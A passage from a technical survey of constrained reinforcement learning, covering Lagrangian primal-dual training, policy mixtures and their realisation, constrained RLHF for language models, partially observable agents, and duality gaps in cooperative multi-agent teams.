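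The Lagrange multipliers act as a memory. While the multiplier for R1 stays above zero, it is proportional to how far the agent's time in R1 has fallen short of the requirement. Once the shortfall is large enough, the agent goes to R1 and stays until it has caught up. The policy is stationary on the enlarged state, which includes the multipliers, but depends on history in the original state, like that of Gan and Mandal's agent, which tracks its remaining reward and cost.

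They prove that almost every run satisfies all the requirements in the long-run average, and that the expected reward is below the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The theorem requires bounded rewards, Slater's condition (some policy satisfies every requirement with room to spare) and unbiased estimates of how well each policy does. In a larger test, an agent in a 10-by-10-unit square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

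The guarantee does not cover the early part of a run. In the small monitoring problem, the Lagrange multipliers start at zero, and the agent spends only a quarter of its time in each monitored region until one of them reaches 1. With a step size of 0.5, each multiplier rises by 0.5 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 1/24 per rollout on average, so reaching 1 takes about 240 steps. For a task with a short horizon or strong discounting, the correction would come too late.

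### Distilling a stored mixture into one policy

A designer who has already stored a good mixture can train a single network to imitate it. The procedure is to draw a policy with the mixture's weights, record a run, repeat this many times, and train the network to predict the recorded actions from the states. The usual training objective maximises the average logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded actions. With enough data, this average is proportional to

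Σ d_mix(s, a) log π(a | s)

where d_mix is the mixture's occupation measure. In each state, the sum is largest when π(a | s) = d_mix(s, a)/d_mix(s), which is the realising policy. Ordinary imitation therefore aims at the right policy, provided that each recorded step has the right weight.

Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, use the same division for long-run averages, which weight all steps equally. Their setting is a unichain environment with any number of costs.

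For discounted costs, the designer can either weight step t by γᵗ or end each recording with probability 1 − γ after every step and count all recorded steps equally. Recordings of a fixed length must be long enough to capture most of the discounted weight. With γ = 0.99, the steps after the first 100 still carry 37% of it. If a designer records the fair mixture in the waiting task for only 100 steps per run, the estimated probability of moving is about 1/64 instead of 1/101, even with the correct weights. The resulting policy spends 61% of its discounted time in state 2, compared with 49.5% for the mixture.

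The designer must also include equal numbers of runs from the two policies, rather than equal numbers of decisions. In the junction task, policy A makes two decisions per run and policy B makes one, so a dataset with 1,000 decisions from each contains 500 runs of A and 1,000 runs of B. A network trained on it chooses action a at junction 1 with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2. If this policy controls the fleet, two thirds of the robots end in parking area Y, above its cap of 60%.

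Small datasets add random errors. Suppose the designer records 20 long runs of the waiting task with γ = 0.9, tossing a fair coin before each to choose the policy. In about a quarter of such datasets, at least 12 of the 20 runs move immediately. With exactly 12, the estimated policy has an expected cost of 5.4 instead of 4.5. Running each policy exactly 10 times removes this error. Training on the stored policies' full action probabilities in the visited states, rather than only on the actions they took, also helps. Neither measure provides data about states that the runs never reach, and estimates remain poor in rarely visited states, which matters most where a single mistake incurs a large cost.

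Errors in the action probabilities can then add up over a run, as in the ε/(1 − γ) bound for networks. A language model's input contains the whole conversation so far, so perfect imitation would also reproduce the mixture's full distribution over texts.

### What regularisation changes

Another way to get a single good policy is to change the training problem so that it no longer has ties. Regularisation does this by adding a small term to the objective, such as an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the agent's choices.

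In the monitoring problem, even a tiny entropy bonus is enough to single out the solution, which is to toss a fair coin in every region. When the Lagrange multipliers are exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward before the bonus, and this policy has the largest bonus. If the requirements were unequal, the multipliers would settle slightly away from 1, making the policy that meets the requirements the best one.

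A toy problem from Li and colleagues shows the effect in numbers. A language model can give one of two answers to a single prompt. The first answer earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but the model may give the first answer at most 30% of the time. The regulariser is a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model. For a fixed price λ and a cost c(y) for each answer y, the best policy has the formula

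π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( (r(y) − λ c(y)) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reference model gives the first answer with probability 0.3, which already solves the constrained problem.

| Price λ | First answer, no regularisation | First answer, β = 0.05 | First answer, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 76% | 34% |
| 1.0 | any probability | 30% | 30% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 5% | 26% |

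Without regularisation, the policy jumps from one extreme to the other as the Lagrange multiplier passes 1. Regularisation gives each value of the multiplier exactly one best policy, and a small change in the multiplier then changes behaviour only by a limited amount. A larger β makes the transition more gradual, but in most problems it also lowers the reward, because it keeps the policy closer to the reference.

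*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to trade off helpfulness and safety when a finished model answers, without retraining it.

Regularising the policy does not always stop the circling. In the toy problem with β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, standard primal-dual training still fails to converge. Li and colleagues therefore use optimistic updates. A simple version steps in the direction 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, where gₜ is the current gradient, on the assumption that the gradient will change by the same amount again. This dampens the circling, and in the toy problem the final policy converges to the solution.

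Some methods regularise the prices as well, by shrinking each price slightly at every update:

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(C − u))

This makes training more stable but relaxes the bound. The multiplier λ can settle at a positive value only when C − u = τλ. With τ = 0.01 and λ = 5, the final policy exceeds its limit by 0.05, unless the designer sets a stricter limit to compensate.

### Guarantees for the final policy

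Lu and colleagues combine entropy regularisation with dual descent. Their algorithm solves the regularised problem almost exactly for each set of Lagrange multipliers before updating them. One version averages the multipliers from the whole of training and solves the problem once more at that average. Averaging is sound because the best penalised value is a convex function of the multipliers. The entropy term ensures that the averaged multipliers have a unique optimal policy, so there is no need to store or mix policies.

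Their theorem covers any number of bounds and assumes Slater's condition. After about 1/ε² policy updates, the fastest version produces a final policy whose loss of reward and violation of each bound are at most of order ε. A simpler version, which updates the policy only once per change in the Lagrange multipliers, needs about 1/ε³·⁵ updates. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as many updates with the fastest version and eleven times as many with the simpler one.

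Many earlier guarantees for the final policy assumed that every state has a positive probability of being the start state, which is false in the junction task. Lu and colleagues remove this assumption, but the junction task with a bound of zero still fails Slater's condition. Since a softmax policy never avoids the hazard completely, the Lagrange multiplier in that task would keep rising indefinitely without regularisation.

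This theory assumes that the agent knows the values of its policies or can estimate them well. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to explore an unknown environment. Its method regularises both the policy and the constraint multipliers, and it handles several constraints. For small environments without approximation errors, the paper reduces the number of episodes in the guarantee from order 1/ε¹⁴ to order 1/ε⁶, so halving the error multiplies the number by 64 instead of 16,384. The bound still grows very fast with the length of an episode, so it describes how learning scales and is not a practical estimate of training time.

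An experiment in a small synthetic environment compares training with and without regularisation over 15,000 policy updates. The unregularised version oscillates more, and a statistic over 30 random seeds confirms the difference. The plots show single seeds because averaging over many would hide the oscillations, just as averaging over iterates does.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that guarantees for primal-dual methods typically limit only the average violation. It sets the stricter goal that every policy the agent runs during training must satisfy all the constraints. A designer could then stop training at any iteration and have a safe policy.

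### Constrained training of language models

Developers often train language models on human judgements of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its constrained version, Safe RLHF, learns a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximises helpfulness under a bound on expected harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model meets this bound, and proposes a version that guarantees it with high probability.

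*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The method first trains one model on judgements of helpfulness, then uses that model's probabilities in place of a reward model while training a second model on judgements of harm. This takes two models, where Safe RLHF takes three.

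Their theorem is about a mixture. After K rounds, the algorithm returns one of its K policies, drawn uniformly at random. The expected excess over the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, apart from errors that depend on the amount and coverage of the data. The guarantee applies to a single bound and does not cover the last policy on its own.

The experiments use simpler procedures than the theorem. One version fixes the Lagrange multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4. Another starts from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and adjusts the multiplier using an existing cost model, which takes less than an hour. Both versions beat all the compared methods on a truthfulness test, according to automatic scores, but the three-model system Beaver-v3 did better on a safety test. The experiments show that the method can produce good single models, but they do not test the guarantee for the random draw.

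Li and colleagues aim for a guarantee on the final model. If the algorithm can adjust the probability of every answer directly, their optimistic method converges to the optimum at a geometric rate, for any number of bounds. For a neural network, it converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the errors in each update. The proof assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a reference model that gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, that minimum is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. The error term for networks depends on the minimum, so the error term may be too large to be useful in practice.

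The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model with about 27,000 training prompts, one reward and one safety constraint. The step sizes were deliberately large to make standard training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored better than the standard one on both helpfulness and safety. However, only the updates to the Lagrange multiplier were optimistic, while the policy updates were standard. The result therefore supports anticipating changes in the multiplier, but the experiment did not test the full algorithm or more than one constraint.

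Both papers bound the average cost over all prompts. This is weaker than a bound for each prompt, especially since their cost models can give harmless answers a negative cost. A model with a cost of −1 on nine prompts and +9 on a tenth averages zero, so it meets a limit of zero. Du and colleagues mention the stricter requirement that every possible answer to every prompt stay within the limit, but consider it too hard to enforce with neural networks. A softmax model cannot meet this requirement if any possible answer exceeds the limit.

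Separate bounds for different groups of prompts are a compromise. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trains a 2-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, limiting harmful help to 10% on harmful prompts and refusals to 10% on harmless ones. Harmless prompts then cannot compensate for harmful ones, but each limit still applies only to the average within its group.

Han found that the Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets the weight on harm, can rise during training without having any effect. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences in their scores by the group's standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, the score is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer is harmful. Raising λ multiplies the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor, so λ cancels out.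 In Han's runs, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without reducing harm. Standardising the reward and the cost separately before applying λ fixes the problem.

Another failure came from the automatic scorer, which reported a refusal rate of 18% on harmless prompts when the true rate was 2%. If a constraint's Lagrange multiplier settles at a positive value below its cap, the true rate equals the limit minus the scorer's bias. With a limit of 10% and a bias of 16 percentage points, the true rate would have to be −6%, which is impossible, so the multiplier for refusals kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less. Han corrected the scorer with a few hundred labelled answers.

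| Training (averages over three seeds) | Harmful answers to 1,037 new adversarial prompts |
|---|---|
| No safety limits | 8.9% |
| Limits, but standardisation cancels the price | 10.2% |
| Price takes effect, scorer uncorrected | 7.6% |
| Price takes effect, scorer corrected | 4.8% |

The final models refused at most 2% of 400 harmless prompts. The limits applied to the training prompts, which Han had selected for difficulty, so a rate below 10% on new prompts is not in itself evidence that the limit worked. The comparison between the rows is stronger evidence, because the fully repaired version produced less harm than unconstrained training with every seed.

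Engineers sometimes cap the penalty weight on a constraint to keep training stable. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for language models that act as general practitioners, caps the weight for missing an urgent case at 6. Once a weight reaches its cap, it works like a fixed penalty, and the policy can keep breaking the bound without further correction. The benchmark therefore reports the measured safety levels and does not treat the constraint as guaranteed.

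## Agents that do not see the full state

A policy may have to act differently in two states to reproduce a mixture, and an agent cannot do this if it cannot tell the states apart. For example, a robot with a single camera may get the same view of a corridor from two different places. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation o with probability β(o | s) in each state s. The rest works as in an ordinary Markov decision process. A memoryless policy chooses action a with probability π(a | o), which depends only on the current observation.

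### Two junctions that look the same

Suppose the two junctions in the junction task look identical. A memoryless policy must then play action a with the same probability p at both, like the neural network that ignored which junction it was at. Unlike in that case, no network would help, because the agent cannot observe which junction it is at.

The outcomes are the same as for that network. A share p(1 − p) of runs ends in the hazard H, so only policies A and B avoid it. Their fair mixture sends half of its runs to Y, and a memoryless policy matches that share only if p = 1/2. If X and Y are parking areas capped at 60% of the fleet, p must again lie between 0.4 and about 0.775.

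| Agent | Ends in X | Ends in Y | Ends in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, p = 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Memoryless, p = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Memoryless, p ≈ 0.775 | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.175 |
| One bit of memory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The lowest hazard within the caps is therefore about 17.5%. One bit of memory reduces it to zero, and the agent can use that bit in two ways. It can record whether it has already passed a junction, and then play action a with probability 1/2 at the first junction and always at later ones. Or it can store the result of a coin toss made before the run and follow A or B accordingly.

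### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists know this problem from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A man in a bar plans his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). At an intersection he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, and he may not use any external memory aid. If driving on is action a and exiting is action b, this is the junction task with different payoffs, where the first exit corresponds to Y, the motel to X, and his home to the hazard.

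The new payoffs reverse the value of the two kinds of randomness. Always driving on earns 1 and always exiting earns 0, so a coin toss in the bar between these two plans can never earn more than 1. If he tosses a coin at each intersection instead and drives on with probability p, he expects

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is 1.25 for a fair coin and reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3. Randomising at each intersection is the only way he can ever get home. In the junction task, the same randomness is the only way to reach the hazard. So neither kind of randomness can replace the other here. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) state the general point: without perfect recall, the equivalence between randomising over plans and randomising at each decision breaks down.

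Piccione and Rubinstein separate absent-mindedness from ordinary forgetting. An agent is absent-minded if two moments of the same run can look the same to it. In the two-payment task, an agent with a stationary policy always knows which state it is in and only forgets whether it has paid. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following work by Isbell in 1957, that randomising at each decision never earns more than the best deterministic plan unless the agent is absent-minded. If it is, there are always some payoffs for which randomising earns more. This result applies to maximising a single payoff, and safety bounds can make randomness necessary even for an agent that forgets nothing.

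The example became famous for a puzzle about when to decide. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches the first intersection once per trip and the second 2/3 times on average, so 60% of his visits are to the first. If he recalculates the best p at an intersection using this belief, he gets 1/3, although driving on with probability 1/3 would lower his expected payoff from 4/3 to 1. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the conflict disappears if he treats his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed. Driving on and exiting are then both worth 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan. A reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argues that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. For a designer who picks a policy before the run, the expected total from the start is what matters, so 2/3 is the right choice.

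### Where the extra equations come from

Müller and Montúfar work out which occupation measures memoryless policies can achieve. These measures still satisfy the flow equations, but partial observation adds further conditions. Suppose states s and s′ always produce the same observation. The agent's action probabilities must then be equal in both. Since an action probability is the occupation of the state-action pair divided by the occupation of the state, this means d(s, a)/d(s) = d(s′, a)/d(s′), or, after clearing the fractions,

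d(s, a) d(s′) = d(s′, a) d(s)

This equation is quadratic. With only two actions a and b, it simplifies to d(s, a) d(s′, b) = d(s, b) d(s′, a).

In the junction task with γ = 0.9, policy A has an occupation of 0.1 for action a at junction 1, 0.09 for action a at junction 2, and zero for action b at both, so both sides of the equation are zero. They are also zero for policy B, which never visits junction 2. For the fair mixture, the left side is 0.05 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.045 = 0.00225, so no memoryless policy can have this occupation measure. The realisation proof relied on the average of two solutions to a linear equation also being a solution, which is generally false for an equation between products.

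Müller and Montúfar point out that the set of occupation measures remains a polytope when each restriction on the policy is a linear condition on the action probabilities in a single state. Suppose a designer requires every action to have a probability of at least 1% in every state, so that the agent keeps exploring. In terms of occupation, this requirement is d(s, a) ≥ 0.01 d(s), which is linear, so the policy that realises a mixture of two such policies also meets it. This can fail when a condition links the action probabilities in different states.

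If each state always produces the same observation, a small set of quadratic equations is enough. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, pick one reference state for each observation and compare all other states that look the same with it. For |S| states, |O| observations and |A| actions, this gives

(|S| − |O|) × (|A| − 1)

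equations. With 100 states, 20 observations and 4 actions there are 240 of them, and with full observation there are none. The method assumes that every policy visits every state with positive probability. If the agent never visited a reference state, its equations would reduce to 0 = 0 and would no longer force the other states to agree.

A noisy sensor leads to inequalities instead. Suppose the agent at each junction gets a signal, "first" or "second", that is right 80% of the time. It can now behave differently at the two junctions, but only to a limited extent. If it always plays a on the signal "second", it still plays b at junction 2 whenever a wrong signal coincides with a choice of b. Its probability of playing b at junction 2 is therefore at least a quarter of its probability of playing b at junction 1. In terms of occupation, this is

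4 d(2, b) d(1) ≥ d(1, b) d(2)

The sensor reduces the lowest possible hazard under the parking caps from 17.5% to about 5.6%, but the agent still cannot achieve the fair mixture.

In general, the degree of such a polynomial is the number of states whose action probabilities appear in the condition. Each probability is a fraction with its own d(s) in the denominator, so clearing the fractions multiplies that many occupations together.

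The number of states that share an observation also determines how the occupation measure responds to a change in the policy. By Cramer's rule for solving linear equations, the occupation of each state is a ratio of two determinants. Each state contributes one row to the matrix, and each term of a determinant is a product of one entry from each row. If k states share an observation, its action probabilities appear in k rows, so the occupation measure is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most k in those probabilities. When k is 1, the occupation measure moves along a straight line, as it did for two policies that differ in one state. For the identical junctions, k is 2 and the path is curved.

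This also makes it harder to find a good policy. Müller and Montúfar show that if an observation reveals the state, a memoryless agent without safety bounds can act deterministically there without losing reward, but if several states share an observation, the best memoryless policy may have to randomise, as the driver does. The reward can also have local maxima that are not global, and finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general.

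The equations are still useful in practice because they turn the search into a problem with a linear objective and polynomial constraints. Müller and Montúfar tested this on random mazes with up to 199 states, in which the agent sees only the eight cells around it. Their method achieved rewards similar to two standard approaches, and its running time grew more slowly with maze size. With discount factors of 0.9999 or more, one of the standard approaches failed to converge in about 15% of the mazes. A safety bound would add one linear inequality to their program. But the solver can stop at a local optimum, and mixing two safe solutions still does not guarantee another safe solution.

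### What memory restores

The simplest remedy is to store the result of the coin flip. This generalizes to finite-state controllers, which are policies with n memory states. Such a controller picks each action from the current observation and memory state, then updates the memory. To mix two of them, a designer can combine their memory states in a joint controller and choose at random, before the run, which controller's states the agent starts in. The agent never moves to the other controller's states, so it follows one controller throughout. The joint controller has 2n memory states, or fewer if the two controllers share some. Two memoryless policies have one memory state each, so their joint controller has two, which is the single bit that solved the junction task.

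Mixing controllers adds few bits of memory, because doubling the number of memory states adds only one bit. Mixing 1,000 controllers of equal size adds about ten bits. However, the designer also has to store the action rules of all 1,000 controllers, which is usually the main difficulty for large neural networks.

A fixed amount of memory does not make the set of achievable occupation measures convex. Müller and Montúfar note that a policy with finite memory is a memoryless policy in a larger system that includes the memory. Polynomial equations of the same kind therefore apply to controllers with exactly n memory states, and mixing two such controllers generally takes more than n states.

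An agent with unlimited memory can use its whole history of observations and actions, so Kuhn's theorem applies. The agent can infer from its past actions which policy the coin would have picked. The formula for the weight b(h) stays the same because it contains only the two policies' action probabilities and no hidden states. At the second of the identical junctions, the agent remembers having played a. Only policy A does that, so the weight on A is 1 and the agent plays a again. If both policies are memoryless, the agent can store this weight instead of the history.

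A third option is to replace the history with a belief, a probability q(s) for each hidden state. After action a and a new observation, the agent updates it by

q′(s′) = Σ q(s) P(s′ | s, a) / Z

for every state s′ that produces this observation, and sets it to zero for all others. (This version assumes a sensor without noise.) The sum runs over all states s, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the new observation, so the beliefs form a fully observed decision process of their own. The expected cost of action a under the belief q is Σ q(s) c(s, a).

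The realisation theorem therefore applies to discounted costs, with beliefs in place of states. With finitely many actions and observations, an agent that starts from a given belief can reach only countably many others, so Borkar's theorem for countable state spaces is enough. In the junction task, the agent starts certain that it is at junction 1 and, after playing a, is certain that it is at junction 2, so it can use the same realising policy as an agent that sees the junctions.

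| What the agent stores | Must it know the transition probabilities? | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| The result of a coin toss | No | The whole law of runs |
| Its history, or the weight b(h) | No | The whole law of runs |
| A belief about the hidden state | Yes | Expected totals |

A policy that chooses actions based on beliefs guarantees only expected totals, because the belief does not necessarily record the agent's past choices. In the two-payment task, the agent always knows its state, so its belief adds no information, and half of its runs still cost 0 or 2 instead of 1.

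Beliefs have a reputation for being intractable because finding the best policy is hard. With unlimited memory, that problem is PSPACE-complete for runs of fixed length, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and it is undecidable for infinite runs. A designer who already has two safe policies can mix them without solving it, since storing the result of a coin flip or updating the weight b(h) takes hardly any computation.

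### An unknown environment as a hidden state

An agent can see every state and still not know how the environment responds to its actions. Suppose the road at junction 1 has become slippery, and an agent that chooses b there slides on to junction 2 with probability 0.2 and otherwise reaches Y. This doesn't affect policy A, but an agent following policy B now reaches junction 2 in a fifth of its runs and steps into the hazard.

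| Policy (junctions visible) | Ends in X | Ends in Y | Ends in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair mixture or its realising policy, dry road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fair mixture, slippery road | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The same realising policy, slippery road | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The realising policy calculated for the dry road is now safer than the mixture it came from. At junction 2 it acts as A does, because only A used to get there, and A's action is the safe one for runs that slip. This is luck, since the realising policy became more dangerous than the mixture when some runs started at junction 2 and the starting distribution later changed. Once the environment changes, the two stop being equivalent, and either can be the safer one. To match the mixture on the slippery road, a stationary policy would have to play b at junction 2 with probability 1/6.

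If the designer doesn't know whether the road is slippery, the road's condition is a hidden state that never changes during a run. The agent sees the junction but not this condition. No stationary policy can match the mixture on both kinds of road, because it would have to play b at junction 2 with probability 0 on one kind and 1/6 on the other. An agent that stores the result of the coin flip or the weight b(h) matches the mixture on both, since neither method uses the transition probabilities.

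A designer could assign a probability to each environment and average over them, but the average can hide a danger. Suppose the road is slippery with probability 0.1 and the bound on the hazard probability is 0.05. Policy B then meets the bound with an average hazard probability of 0.02, although its hazard probability is 0.2 when the road is slippery.

*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* judges a policy by its worst environment. The environments are a finite list of possible starting states, one of which is the true one, and the agent maximises its smallest expected reward over the list. The best policy may need to randomise. In one example with two possible starting states and a single decision, action b is optimal from one state and action a from the other, so choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Actions c and d are not optimal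 from either state, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees 0.75.

The paper proves that such a mixture never needs more than n deterministic policies for n environments. The proof is the same as for several safety bounds, except that the list of a policy's expected rewards in the n environments replaces its outcome profile. The paper's general bound is far larger, because a deterministic policy for a run of k steps must fix an action for every possible sequence of observations, and there are a huge number of such policies. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, the general bound allows for a mixture of 2¹⁰²⁴ policies.

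The agent can also learn about its environment as it acts. It keeps a separate belief for each possible environment and rules one out once it makes an observation that would be impossible there. Because the mixture contains a limited number of policies, finding the best guaranteed reward is still PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single known environment.

If each of K safety costs must stay within its bound in each of n environments, a policy must satisfy nK bounds. If two policies satisfy all of them, so does their start-of-run mixture. A stationary policy may not be able to replace this mixture, but a policy with memory can.

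### Teams without a shared coin

According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Isbell instead treated a decision maker with imperfect recall as an organisation. Its members have the same interests but act at different moments, each following instructions from a common plan. In this reading, the absent-minded driver is two drivers with identical instructions, neither of whom knows what the other has done.

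Even if every member of a team sees the full state, the team may be unable to reproduce a mixture of two joint policies when its members randomize independently. Suppose two agents must pick the same option, left or right, at the same moment. If they toss one shared coin, they use each option half the time and never mismatch, but if each tosses its own coin, they mismatch half the time.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study teams of this kind under safety constraints. All agents see the state, but each chooses its action independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. This gives another set of quadratic equations for the occupation measure. For two agents with two options each, they come down to

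d(s, left-left) d(s, right-right) = d(s, left-right) d(s, right-left)

For "both left" and for "both right", both sides of the equation are zero. For their fair mixture in a single decision, the left-hand side is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the right-hand side is zero. The equation has the same form as the one for the identical junctions, with a second agent in place of the second junction.

Memory can help if the task repeats. Suppose the agents choose at every step, γ is 0.9, and agent 1 may spend at most 60% of its discounted time on either option. Under independent stationary policies, agent 1 picks left with some probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and however agent 2 responds, they mismatch at least 40% of the time. If both agents can count steps, they can alternate between left and right together, starting with left. They then spend about 53% of their discounted time on left and never mismatch.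 Counting steps coordinates the agents as a shared coin flip would, but it can't do this if there is only one decision to make.

### Duality gaps in teams

For a single agent that sees the state, replacing the bounds with well-chosen Lagrange multipliers leaves no duality gap. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024) report in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* that cooperating agents can have a positive gap, citing Chen and colleagues, who construct an example with a gap of 3/4.

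Their proof also shows that the gap for independent agents is exactly the reward they lose by not having a shared coin. For fixed Lagrange multipliers, the team faces an unconstrained problem, which always has a deterministic solution. Deterministic agents don't need a shared coin, so the best penalised value is the same with and without one. With a shared coin, the team acts like a single agent and the gap is zero. The gap for independent agents is positive only if every optimal joint policy correlates their choices.

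This weakens the guarantees for primal-dual training. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on a weighted sum of the constraint violations, but during training the bound falls only to twice the duality gap, not to zero. In their example with a gap of 3/4, every policy the algorithm produces violates a constraint. An alternative method uses no Lagrange multipliers and works directly on whichever constraint the team is violating. In the same example, it gets close to the best independent policy if it starts from a suitable point. In a second example, the primal-dual algorithm finds the optimum in one iteration, while the alternative never satisfies the constraint from certain starting points.

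Kahe and Kebriaei accept the gap and use Lagrange multipliers to solve the problem. Each agent keeps its own estimate of every multiplier and compares it with its neighbours' estimates until they agree. Even then, an agent cannot tell from the multipliers which option the others are about to choose.

A theorem in *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) appears to contradict all this. According to the theorem, the duality gap is zero for teams whose members see different things, provided that the constraint costs are bounded and the main cost is bounded from below. Khan and Subramanian let agents use their whole histories, whereas the agents of Chen and colleagues use only the current state. A shared coin cannot explain the disagreement, because Khan and Subramanian explicitly exclude one, both in this paper and in a longer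 treatment, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023).

A single round of the matching task, where the agents have no history to use, shows that histories cannot explain it either. Suppose a mismatch has cost 1 and agent 1 may pick each option with probability at most 0.6. The task meets the theorem's conditions, and a fair coin stays 0.1 below both caps. Independent agents cannot get the mismatch probability below 0.4, which they reach, for example, if agent 1 picks left with probability 0.6 and agent 2 always picks left.

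Suppose the caps are replaced with penalties, weighted by nonnegative multipliers λ for left and μ for right. The penalised cost of "both left" is then 0.4λ − 0.6μ, and that of "both right" is 0.4μ − 0.6λ. Their average is −0.1(λ + μ), so at least one of them is zero or less for any choice of multipliers. The highest value that the multipliers can guarantee is therefore 0, and the duality gap is 0.4, so the theorem as stated is false for teams of two or more.

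The error lies in the use of a minimax theorem, which requires a convex set of policies and a cost that is convex on that set. Khan and Subramanian let each agent draw its policy from its own distribution, independently of the others. There are two ways to average two such arrangements:

- Toss one coin to decide which arrangement the whole team uses. The expected cost then averages correctly, but the agents' choices become correlated, and the result is no longer in the set.
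- Average each agent's distribution separately. The result stays in the set, but the cost is not convex. Halfway between "both left" and "both right", the mismatch probability is 1/2, although it is zero at both ends.

The proof uses a set that is convex under one kind of averaging and a cost that is convex under the other. The two kinds of averaging coincide when there is only one agent, so the argument works in that case.

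The same researchers have since changed their position. Khan and Subramanian (2025), in *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, write that strong duality in general requires joint randomisation by the team. They prove that anything the team can achieve when each agent randomises over policies on its own, it can also achieve by randomising separately at each decision, which is Kuhn's theorem applied to each agent. The team can achieve more by randomising jointly over its policies.

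They also show that, with finitely many observations, joint mixtures have the same occupation measures as the policies of a coordinator. The coordinator is an imaginary extra agent that sees only what all members see. At each step it gives every member a rule, possibly chosen at random, for acting on that member's private information. The members don't need a real coordinator if they all know its random choices.

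A designer can give all agents the same random seed before the run. Each agent then generates the same sequence of random numbers and can work out the coordinator's choices without communication. A random signal from the environment also works if all agents observe it before they act.

Primal-dual training can also supply a shared coin. In the matching task, it switches between "both left" and "both right" as the Lagrange multipliers change, and each of these policies breaks a cap. If the designer draws one training round at random and gives every agent its policy from that round, the draw serves as the shared coin, and the team can meet both caps on average. If the agents draw their rounds independently, they again mismatch about half the time.
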